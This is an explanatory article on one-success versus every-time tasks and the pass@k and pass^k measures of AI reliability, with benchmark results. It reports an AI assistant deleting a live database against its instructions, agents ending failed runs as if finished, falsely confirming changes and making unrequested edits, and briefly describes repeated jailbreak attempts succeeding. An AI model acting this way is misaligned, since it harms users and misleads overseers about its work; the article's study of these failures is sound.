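# One-success and every-time tasks in forecasting the impact of AI

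## What is the difference between one-success and every-time tasks?

A one-success task needs only one good result to be valuable, so failed attempts do little harm. Examples are searching for a mathematical proof or for a security flaw in a program. An every-time task is useful only if nearly every attempt succeeds, because each failure does serious harm. The usual examples are paying invoices and driving a car. The distinction matters for forecasts about AI because AI models are inconsistent: a model can solve a problem once and fail at the same problem the next time. Such a model may be very valuable for finding proofs but useless for paying invoices. AI could therefore change mathematics and hacking well before it can run an accounts department. Forecasters disagree about whether this will happen and how long the delay would be.

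Suppose a model succeeds in seven out of ten attempts at each of two jobs. In the first, a mathematician asks it to prove a lemma and runs each attempt through a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. If the check fails, she asks again. She will very probably have a valid proof within a few tries, and the failed attempts will only have used some computing time. Even a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would be good enough for her if each attempt took little enough computing time.

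A shop uses the same model to handle refunds. Three in ten customers get the wrong amount, a refund that the shop's rules forbid, or no refund when they are owed one. Trying again helps little, because the money has already left the account and the shop does not know which cases were wrong. It could pay a clerk to check every case, but the clerk would then be doing much of the original job.

### Four features

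The model's success rate is the same in both places. Four features of the use make the difference:

| Feature | Searching for a proof | Processing refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the user can afford | Hundreds or thousands | One per customer |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Some computing time | Lost money, an angry customer, sometimes damage that nobody can undo |
| Recognising success | A proof checker settles it at once | Often only a complaint or an audit, weeks later |
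| Success rate the use demands | Can be far below 1% | Close to 100% |

Every-time tasks need a success rate close to 100%, but how close varies enormously from task to task. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* says that real tasks often require 95% or higher, though it adds that the right general figure is unclear. Human drivers make a mistake about once in 400,000 miles, or every seven years, according to a figure quoted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which surveys how safety-critical industries treat failure and tries to measure AI by their standards. Paying small invoices and flying an airliner are both every-time tasks, so a claim that AI can or cannot do such tasks is too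 vague to be useful unless it specifies the success rate required.

Failures also differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as the same failure. One of their cases is the AI assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade that. For some uses, a model that fails often but harmlessly is better than one that fails rarely but does serious damage.

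A task can have some features of a one-success task and lack others. A chemist can generate thousands of candidate drugs on a computer and needs only one that works, but finding out whether a candidate works takes years of trials in patients, so only a handful can be tested. Most real tasks similarly fall somewhere between the proof and the refund. A task can also shift toward one type or the other. If the shop's clerk approves each refund before any money leaves the account, a failed attempt wastes a minute of the clerk's time but doesn't lose the shop any refund money. Programming becomes more of an every-time task as code gets closer to real users. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that much casual programming with AI tolerates mistakes, while any mistake in production code may create a security hole and leak the personal data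 of millions of people.

Whole jobs mix the two kinds of task even more. A mathematician searches for proofs, but she also marks exams and referees papers, where a careless error does harm. A hacker can fail a thousand times at finding a flaw, but may get only one chance to use it without setting off an alarm. Epoch AI gives this bundling as one reason people still wrote their own emails in 2025, when models could write a decent email in seconds. Replying to a job offer, for example, involves knowing the recipient's calendar and whether they want the job. If AI takes over the part of a job that tolerates failure, a person may still have to do the rest, and the change would not show up in a count of automated jobs.

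Adam Mastroianni drew a similar, older distinction in Experimental History's *Science is a strong-link problem*, between weak-link problems, where overall quality depends on the worst parts, and strong-link problems, where it depends on the best. Food safety is a weak-link problem because one poisonous meal outweighs many good ones. Venture capital is a strong-link problem because one enormous success pays for a portfolio of bankrupt start-ups. Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) connects weak-link problems to what economists call O-ring production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The distinction between one-success and every-time tasks is easier to measure than Mastroianni's, because it is about repeated attempts by one AI rather than many people's contributions to a whole field or system.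 Karpathy expressed it in programming terms in a 2025 talk, recorded in Wang (2025), *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In code, any() is true if at least one item on a list is true, and all() is true only if every item is.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model then samples, meaning it picks one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often.

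The effect grows when the model works as an agent, acting over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. One different word early on can lead the agent to run a different search, open a different file and end with a different result. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the customer's instructions and the workings of the shop's database stayed the same from run to run. Sampling in the messages of the agent and the simulated customer was enough to make some runs succeed and others fail.

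This variety helps with one-success tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the best temperature for one of its models was 0.2 when the model had a single attempt at a programming problem and 0.8 when it had a hundred. More varied attempts included more bad ones, but only the best one counted. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues describe variation as a problem in itself in aviation and nuclear power. Regulators want flight software to respond in exactly the same way each time, and good average performance does not make up for unexpected behavior.

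### The three measures

Researchers measure performance on these tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The scoring rule is one form of checker, which is anything that distinguishes good results from bad ones, such as a test, a proof checker, a person or another model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, warns against treating an agent's account of its work as the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

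Three measures summarise repeated attempts:

- **pass@1** is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- **pass@k** ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds.
- **pass^k** ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed.

With one attempt, all three measures are equal. As the number of attempts increases, pass@k can only rise or stay level, and pass^k can only fall or stay level.

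Pass@k comes from research on programs that write programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had a system translate plain descriptions of code into working code, and counted a program as solved if any version the system produced within a fixed number of attempts passed the tests. The system solved 44.7% of the programs with 100 attempts, against about a quarter with only its top guess. Two years later OpenAI made the measure standard, when Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, a model trained on public code, and a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% when any of 100 attempts could count. The higher figure depends on having a way to identify the successful attempt, which the benchmark's tests provided but a user often lacks.

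Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced pass^k in 2024. Their benchmark gives an agent a shop's or an airline's rulebook and database, and a second model plays the customer. The agent passes if it gives the customer the necessary information and leaves the database in exactly the right state. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with "discovery" and propose pass^k for work that needs "reliability and consistency". GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its chance of getting the same task right eight times in a row was about 25%. Anthropic's engineers now similarly recommend pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents that customers rely on.

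Neither measure fits its kind of task perfectly. A refunds desk receives thousands of different requests rather than the same one eight times, and a model can be steady on each yet wrong on some. Consistency is how far repeated attempts at the same task end the same way, whether in success or in failure. Rabanser and colleagues observe that two agents can have the same average success rate even though one fails predictably at certain tasks and the other fails at random. The shop can manage with a model that always handles seven types of request and always botches the other three, since staff can take those three. But if the mathematician's lemma is among the problems that the model always fails at, a thousand attempts get her no further than one. She would be better off with a model that fails at random, which would not work for the shop.

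### The strong and the weak claim

The forecast that AI will take over one-success tasks before every-time tasks has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the delay lasts years. AI would produce theorems and drug candidates for laboratories and exploits for criminals, while people still drove taxis and paid invoices because AI was not yet dependable enough. In the weak form, the order is the same, but the delay is short and shrinking.

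An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, comes close to the strong form. It argues that models may have "flashes of brilliance" before they stop making mistakes. Scientific progress depends mostly on the best ideas, and bad ones usually do little harm, so AI may automate AI research earlier than fields such as surgery, which need very high robustness. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is similarly optimistic about work where failure does little harm. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person years to decades, if the results are easy and cheap to verify.

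Karpathy is the best-known advocate of the other half of the strong claim, that dependable service takes a long time to achieve. He told Patel that he had a perfect ride in a prototype from the self-driving company Waymo around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He describes what followed as a "march of nines". Getting something to work 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second, 99.9% is the third, and each takes as much work as the one before. His team at Tesla got through two or three in five years. Patel objected that much of that time went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models have from the start, so other kinds of work need not take as long. Karpathy was not convinced that models start with that much, and said that they still have many gaps.

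Many people think low reliability already limits what AI is useful for. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of checking the output, was the most common concern about AI. Schmid (2025) says in *Pass@k vs Pass^k* that a customer-support agent that fails every third request is not ready for use. Neither source shows that the limit will last for years.

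The main evidence for the weak claim is the trend in AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a given rate. Using 2025 figures, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* calculated that models would reach 80% success on a task 14 months after reaching 50%. Faster progress would shorten that lag. But 80% is too low for the shop, let alone an airline, and according to Karpathy, most of the work is in adding the remaining nines. The weak claim could be right about tasks where 95% success is enough, and the strong claim about tasks that require 99.999%.

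Research may not be a one-success task, however. AI researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* named reliability among the obstacles to automating their own work. A failed experiment usually does little harm, but an undetected error in an early experiment makes everything that builds on it wrong as well. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI go further and expect AI to take over many other remote jobs before it can automate most research. As *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises their view, this is because research requires long-term planning, skill with computers, and often physical work in a laboratory.

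The same post gives reasons unrelated to tolerance for failure for expecting AI research to be automated early. AI researchers earn high salaries, few rules require a human to do their work, and AI companies know that work better than any other. So if AI automates research before customer service, that alone will not confirm the strong claim. A fairer test would compare tasks that are similar in pay, regulation and difficulty but differ in how much failure is tolerable.

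## How does the number of attempts change the chance of success?

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds the rest of the time. All k succeed with probability p^k. So for a single task:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

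If a model finds a valid proof in 5% of attempts, the chance that 59 attempts all fail is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A mathematician who runs it 59 times therefore has about a 95% chance of getting a proof. If a shop wants a 95% chance that the model handles 20 refunds in a row correctly, the model's success rate on each refund must be 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%.

The mathematician needs roughly 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of one success, where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, she needs about 3,000 attempts. The shop needs a model that fails only about once in 20,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting all 1,000 refunds right.

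At p = 50%, ten attempts give a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%. This calculation holds for a single task with a known p, but a benchmark score is an average over many tasks. Putting that average into the formulas overstates the gap between pass@10 and pass^10, and so overstates the evidence for a long delay between one-success and every-time tasks.

### Tasks differ in difficulty

If a model averages 50% because it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, pass@k and pass^k both stay at 50% however many attempts it makes.

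METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes something in between. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third are coin tosses, the average is 50%, and:

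- pass@k = 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^k), which levels off at two thirds
- pass^k = 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^k, which levels off at one third

After five attempts, both curves are within about one percentage point of those limits. If the average were the same but difficulty did not vary, the curves would approach 100% and zero.

The limits are uncertain because METR normally runs each task only six times. "Always" therefore probably means six out of six, and a task with a true success rate of 90% would produce that result about half the time. Some of the tasks in the "never" group may have a success rate of a few percent. Over hundreds of attempts, pass@k could rise well above two thirds and pass^k could fall well below one third. Six runs can't reliably distinguish a p of zero from a p of 1%, a difference that matters enormously to someone who can make a thousand attempts.

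When success rates differ between tasks, applying the simple formulas to a benchmark average always overstates pass@k and understates pass^k. This happens because p^k curves upward as p rises, so the average of p^k across tasks is never smaller than the average p raised to the power k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, consider a model that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Applying the formulas to that average gives a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Calculating each task separately and then averaging, as they recommend, gives 75% and 8%.

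Assuming that all problems are equally hard can greatly overstate how much repeated attempts help. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark's problems with one attempt at each. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have raised that to 97%, but even a hundred raised it only to 70.2%. Chen and colleagues print three of the problems, on which Codex's success rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. For a 95% chance of solving each, Codex would need 2, 17 and 598 attempts respectively.

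### How the spread of difficulty sets both curves

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies across tasks. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). If both are large, all tasks have nearly the same success rate. If both equal 1, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most success rates near 0 or 100%.

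Both curves can be derived one attempt at a time. The first attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability a/(a + b). A success is evidence that the task is one of the easier ones, so the chance that the next attempt also succeeds rises to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), then to (a + 2)/(a + b + 2), and so on. Multiplying the first k of these fractions gives pass^k. Replacing a with b in the numerators gives the chance of k failures in a row, and subtracting that from 1 gives pass@k. With an even spread, the successive chances of success are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., k/(k + 1), and their product is 1/(k + 1). The chance of 20 successes in a row is then about 5%, compared with about one in a million if every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt.

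| Success rates across tasks (average 50%) | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 97% | 3% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Evenly spread (a = b = 1) | 83% | 17% | 95% | 5% |
| U-shaped (a = b = 0.5) | 75% | 25% | 87% | 13% |
| One third at 100%, one third at 50%, one third at 0% | 66% | 34% | 67% | 33% |
| Half at 100%, half at 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

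The U-shape is realistic for at least some models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The model succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks (pass@20) and every time on 10.9% (pass^20). A Beta distribution with the same average and a + b = 1.2 gives 91% for pass@20 and 11% for pass^20.

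The intraclass correlation measures the spread more directly. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than luck on the same task. It is 0 if every task has the same success rate and 1 if the model either always or never solves each task. For a Beta distribution it equals 1/(a + b + 1). In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. GPT-5's intraclass correlation was between 0.63 and 0.77 on the three difficulty levels, which implies an a + b of only 0.3 to 0.6 and a deeply U-shaped distribution.

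For two attempts, pass^2 can be calculated from the average m and the intraclass correlation without assuming a particular distribution. It equals m² plus the intraclass correlation times m(1 − m). GPT-5 averaged 54% on the middle level, which gives a pass^2 of about 48%, compared with 29% from m² alone.

The effect of repeated attempts varies by model and benchmark. The older GPT-4o had an intraclass correlation of only 0.30 on GAIA's hardest questions, so luck accounted for most of the variation. On FRAMES, a benchmark about combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o but had a lower intraclass correlation, 0.50 against 0.74.

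### Why pass@k often rises slowly

After k attempts, a model has probably solved most tasks whose success rate per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and few of those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, doubling the attempts roughly halves the unsolved share. The share falls more slowly if many tasks have success rates near zero. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, the unsolved share eventually follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to k^(−a), where a is the distribution's first parameter.

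Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted this model to curves for several language models on mathematics and coding problems. The parameter corresponding to a was typically about 0.35. At that value, halving the number of unsolved problems takes about seven times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 700 times as many. Levi also included a ceiling on pass@k, because a Beta distribution on its own implies that enough attempts would solve every problem.

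The power law is surprising at first, because the chance of still having failed at any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that both patterns occur in the same data. It also proved that, under mild conditions, the average across problems follows a power law exactly when the distribution of p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, follows a power law near zero. After many attempts, most of the remaining failures come from a small group of very hard problems.

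Some of the data came from attempts to jailbreak AI models, meaning to get them to comply with harmful requests they are supposed to refuse. For most of the models, the attackers' success followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where every harmful request eventually worked within the number of attempts allowed. This left no especially hard requests to slow the rise, so the overall success rate rose faster than any power law. Someone defending a model therefore can't count on attackers' success rising as slowly as a power law would predict.

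Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark design partly causes the pattern, because designers choose problems with a range of difficulties. If so, an exponent measured on a benchmark may not predict the exponent on a real workload well.

Pass^k depends instead on how many tasks have a p very close to 1, and it eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). A model can therefore improve at one end of the distribution and not the other. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Its average on business tasks rose from about 52% to 61%, and its pass^k also rose, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. This is some evidence that a model can become more reliable without first becoming able to do more tasks.

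### Estimating the curves from real runs

Researchers don't know a task's true p, only that c of n recorded attempts succeeded. Putting c/n into the formulas in place of p is the obvious method, but it gives answers that are wrong on average. If p is 50%, the true pass^2 is 25%. Two recorded attempts will have a success rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the squared rates average 37.5%. The same method gives an average pass@2 of 62.5%, when the true figure is 75%.

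The mistake is that squaring the rate allows the same recorded attempt to count twice. The standard estimators avoid this by choosing k different attempts from the n. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, they are:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If three of ten attempts succeed, for example, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, whereas treating the observed 30% success rate as the true rate gives 83%. Chen and colleagues proved that their pass@k estimator is right on average whenever the number of attempts is at least k, and used 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Yao and colleagues provided the matching estimator for pass^k. A benchmark score is the average of the estimates for each task.

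Estimating pass^1000 this way takes at least 1,000 runs of each task, which is a serious limitation for every-time tasks. A model with a true success rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20, so a perfect record over 20 runs is weak evidence that a model is ready to pay invoices.

Running the same tasks more times also provides no information about other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the model's average on tasks of that kind, when the correct figure was 7.3.

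### Long chains of steps

Many tasks also have several steps that must all go right. If a refund takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the refund succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. Five such refunds take 100 steps, and all five succeed about 37% of the time. To complete a single 20-step refund 99% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

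Long chains of steps are much less of a problem for one-success tasks than for every-time tasks. An agent that gets each step right only 80% of the time completes a 20-step chain in about 1.2% of attempts. That rate is far too low for refunds, which must be right every time, but 259 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But small improvements per step can make long chains much more reliable. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

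These figures assume that no mistake can be repaired and that every step has the same chance of failure, which the constant-hazard model of long tasks also assumes. A more general rule multiplies together each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested this rule in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) on ten tasks chosen for being highly sequential. It predicted success well when they required the agent to complete every intermediate step in order. When they graded only the final answer, the true success rate fell outside the predicted range on seven of the ten tasks, and the predictions were consistently too low. Agents sometimes reached the right answer by another route. The 82% may therefore be too low for work where only the outcome matters and the agent has other ways to reach it.

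### Correlated errors

Everything so far assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, but they may not be. A website the agent needs may be down for an hour, or one attempt may change a file that the next one relies on. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt to prevent the second problem.

Correlation lowers pass@k and raises pass^k. In the extreme case, where all attempts share the same fate, both equal p for every k. For a milder case, suppose that a shared cause decides all the attempts together a fraction r of the time, and that they are otherwise independent:

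- pass@k = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)
- pass^k = r × p + (1 − r) × p^k

If r is 20%, the mathematician's 5% model gives her at most an 81% chance of a proof, however many attempts she makes in that batch. The same r raises pass^20 from 12% to 28% for a model with a p of 90%.

Levi describes correlation between attempts as reducing their effective number. In one version of his model, 100 attempts are equivalent to only about five independent ones. This model fits the measured curves about as well as the one based on varied difficulty, so the shape of a pass@k curve can't show whether correlation or varied difficulty is responsible.

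The best response to a failed attempt depends on why it failed. Trying again tomorrow may work if a website was down, but a different model may help more if the task is too hard for the first one. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) provides a way to measure the benefit of using different agents, by comparing repeated runs of one agent with the same number of runs divided among several. Suppose one agent always solves the first of two tasks and never the second, while another does the reverse. Two attempts at each task by either agent solve only one of the tasks, but one attempt at each task by each agent solves both.

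A higher pass^k is not necessarily better for the shop if it comes from correlated errors. Suppose the shop processes 1,000 refunds a day with a success rate of 99.9%. It will average one wrong refund a day whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, about 37% of days have no mistakes, and most of the others have one or two. If they are perfectly correlated, 999 days in 1,000 have no mistakes, and on the remaining day all 1,000 refunds are wrong.

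## What happens when current systems repeat the same task?

When current agents repeat tasks, they complete many more of them at least once than every time, though the gap is much narrower than it would be if all tasks were equally hard. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for four friends or reconciling freight charges. The tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. A typical task has a request of about 40 words and a folder of nearly 200 files, some outdated or contradictory.

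Each model ran in five harnesses, which are the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. In each harness, it attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model was left out of one harness, so there were 53,100 runs in total. A run passed only if it met every criterion for the task, including safety criteria.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks (pass@3) and all three on 48.8% (pass^3). If every attempt at every task had the same 62.5% chance, those figures would be about 95% and 24%. The three measured percentages are enough to work out how often each number of successes occurred:

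| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If every attempt had a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

About two thirds of Astra's failed attempts were on tasks that it failed all three times. If Astra were equally likely to fail every task, that share would be 14%. The intraclass correlation is roughly 0.6, close to what Mustahsan and colleagues found for GPT-5 on GAIA. Most of Astra's failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and a third try helps little on those.

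These failures may also be specific to a harness, since the three attempts in each group all used the same one. On the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness only because it didn't name the files behind its choice. In the OpenClaw harness, only one of nine attempts failed for that reason alone. When an agent keeps failing, changing the software around the model might help more than running it again.

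The harness also affected consistency. Astra passed all three attempts on 54.7% of tasks in Codex and 37.7% in Claude Code, a gap of 17 percentage points. Its average success rate differed by about nine points between the two harnesses.

Across all combinations of model and harness, the average success rate was 44.4% for single attempts, 61.2% for at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) and 28.2% for success in all three (pass^3). Dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt rate gives the chance that two more attempts succeed after one has. That chance was 78% for Astra, 63% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A weaker model would have a lower ratio even if its results varied no more between attempts than Astra's. But Muse Wonder Full had a ratio of only 55%, although its single-attempt average was almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5's, at about 47%, so average success explains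 little of the difference between those two.

### What ShellBench counts as a failure

Many of these failures would not matter much to a user. In the restaurant task, the models together chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported its budget and timing, which the request required. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding stale information, Astra's average rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

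The safety failures are more worrying for every-time tasks. Astra failed at least one safety criterion in 9.4% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, and the rate for all models together was 15.7%. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed a safety criterion. In the freight task, which comes closest to paying invoices, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

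Some of the safety criteria measure completeness. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that models failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the child failed it. Koc and colleagues did not measure how much harm each failure would do, so the 9.4% includes both omissions and actions that could cost money or reveal private information.

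Errors in judging also make agents look less consistent than they are. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and it agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual criteria. The humans disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes, so it was more often too strict than too lenient. In a separate check, Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

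*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) acknowledges that each run in the main results received only one verdict, so some of the variation may come from the judge. Suppose an agent always does a task correctly and the judge wrongly fails 5% of runs at random. The measured pass^3 would be 86%, while pass@3 would stay near 100%. Judge errors therefore probably widen Astra's 26-point gap between the two on ShellBench somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

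### Twenty attempts at business tasks

Three attempts are too few to show much about tasks that must go right every time. Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 business tasks from Li and colleagues, gives each model 20 attempts at every task. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Code compares the records at the end of each run with the required ones, so inconsistent judging affects the results much less than in ShellBench. A model also grades the final reply on only 30 of the tasks.

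The benchmark's best-known result comes from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, in which GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.36% of single attempts but had a pass^20 of only 25.25%, meaning that it passed 128 of the 507 tasks all 20 times. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.62% for the same model because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power and average the results. With this method, a task that the model passed 19 times out of 20 still adds 0.95^20, or 36% of a full pass. They chose it, despite its upward bias, because it distinguishes better between models on hard tasks.

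Counting only tasks with 20 successes out of 20 avoids the problem. It also lowers the figure for Qwen3.8-27B from 10.9% to 7.5%. These are the results for six of the 18 models:

| Model | Average success | At least once in 20 | All 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
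| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would suit opposite kinds of work, although their average success rates are nearly the same and a forecast based on those averages would treat them as equals. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, which is useful when one success is enough, but it solved only 13% every time. Astra failed all 20 attempts on 147 tasks but succeeded every time on 231. Its results were mixed on a quarter of tasks, compared with 80% for Kimi-K3.

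Neither model is ready to run a refunds desk alone, but Astra comes closer because it fails more predictably.

Failed runs are hard to spot from the outside. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some records and ended the conversation as if the job were done. In 67%, the last tool the agent used also returned no error message. In 43%, the agent left a change that nobody had asked for. In an example from Microsoft, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent confirms that it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

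The 20 attempts differ because a second model plays the customer and phrases its replies differently each time, so pass^20 also measures whether the agent can handle that variety. Li and colleagues checked about 19,000 of these replies with AI judges, which flagged 6.3% as containing unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they sampled. Technical errors also count as failures. If problems like these, outside the agent's control, spoiled 1% of runs, a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of 82%.

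The simulated customers are also easier to deal with than many real ones. They stay patient, never change their minds and are told not to make up facts. An agent serving a shop's real customers might be less consistent than Thinkingbox suggests.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be small because an agent consistently fails, as well as because it consistently succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, had agents attempt each task three times. GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt at one group of 18 tasks, so its pass@3 and pass^3 were both zero. On another group of 48 tasks, its pass@3 was 54% and its pass^3 was 31%. It is more useful to know how many tasks were consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved, the three groups used in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

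### How the measurements began

Researchers studied the benefits of repetition before its costs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) asked how many more problems a model could solve if it had thousands of attempts. Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: two of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs and one of competitive programming. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in public software, where each attempt involves many steps of reading and editing code.

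DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If all the faults had been equally hard, 250 attempts with a 15.9% chance of success each would have fixed essentially all of them, so the 44% left unfixed is another sign of how much the faults varied in difficulty.

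Repeated attempts with one model could also cost less than single attempts with a more expensive one. With the same agent software, DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of faults for about $11 in total when given five attempts at each. With one attempt per fault, GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

The share of problems solved kept rising with more attempts across most models and tasks, often in a smooth curve. Brown and colleagues fitted the curve with the formula log(c) ≈ a × k^b, where c is the share solved, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model and task. The formula fitted poorly on some of the formal proofs. Within a family of models, small and large models needed roughly the same multiple of attempts to go from one given share to another.

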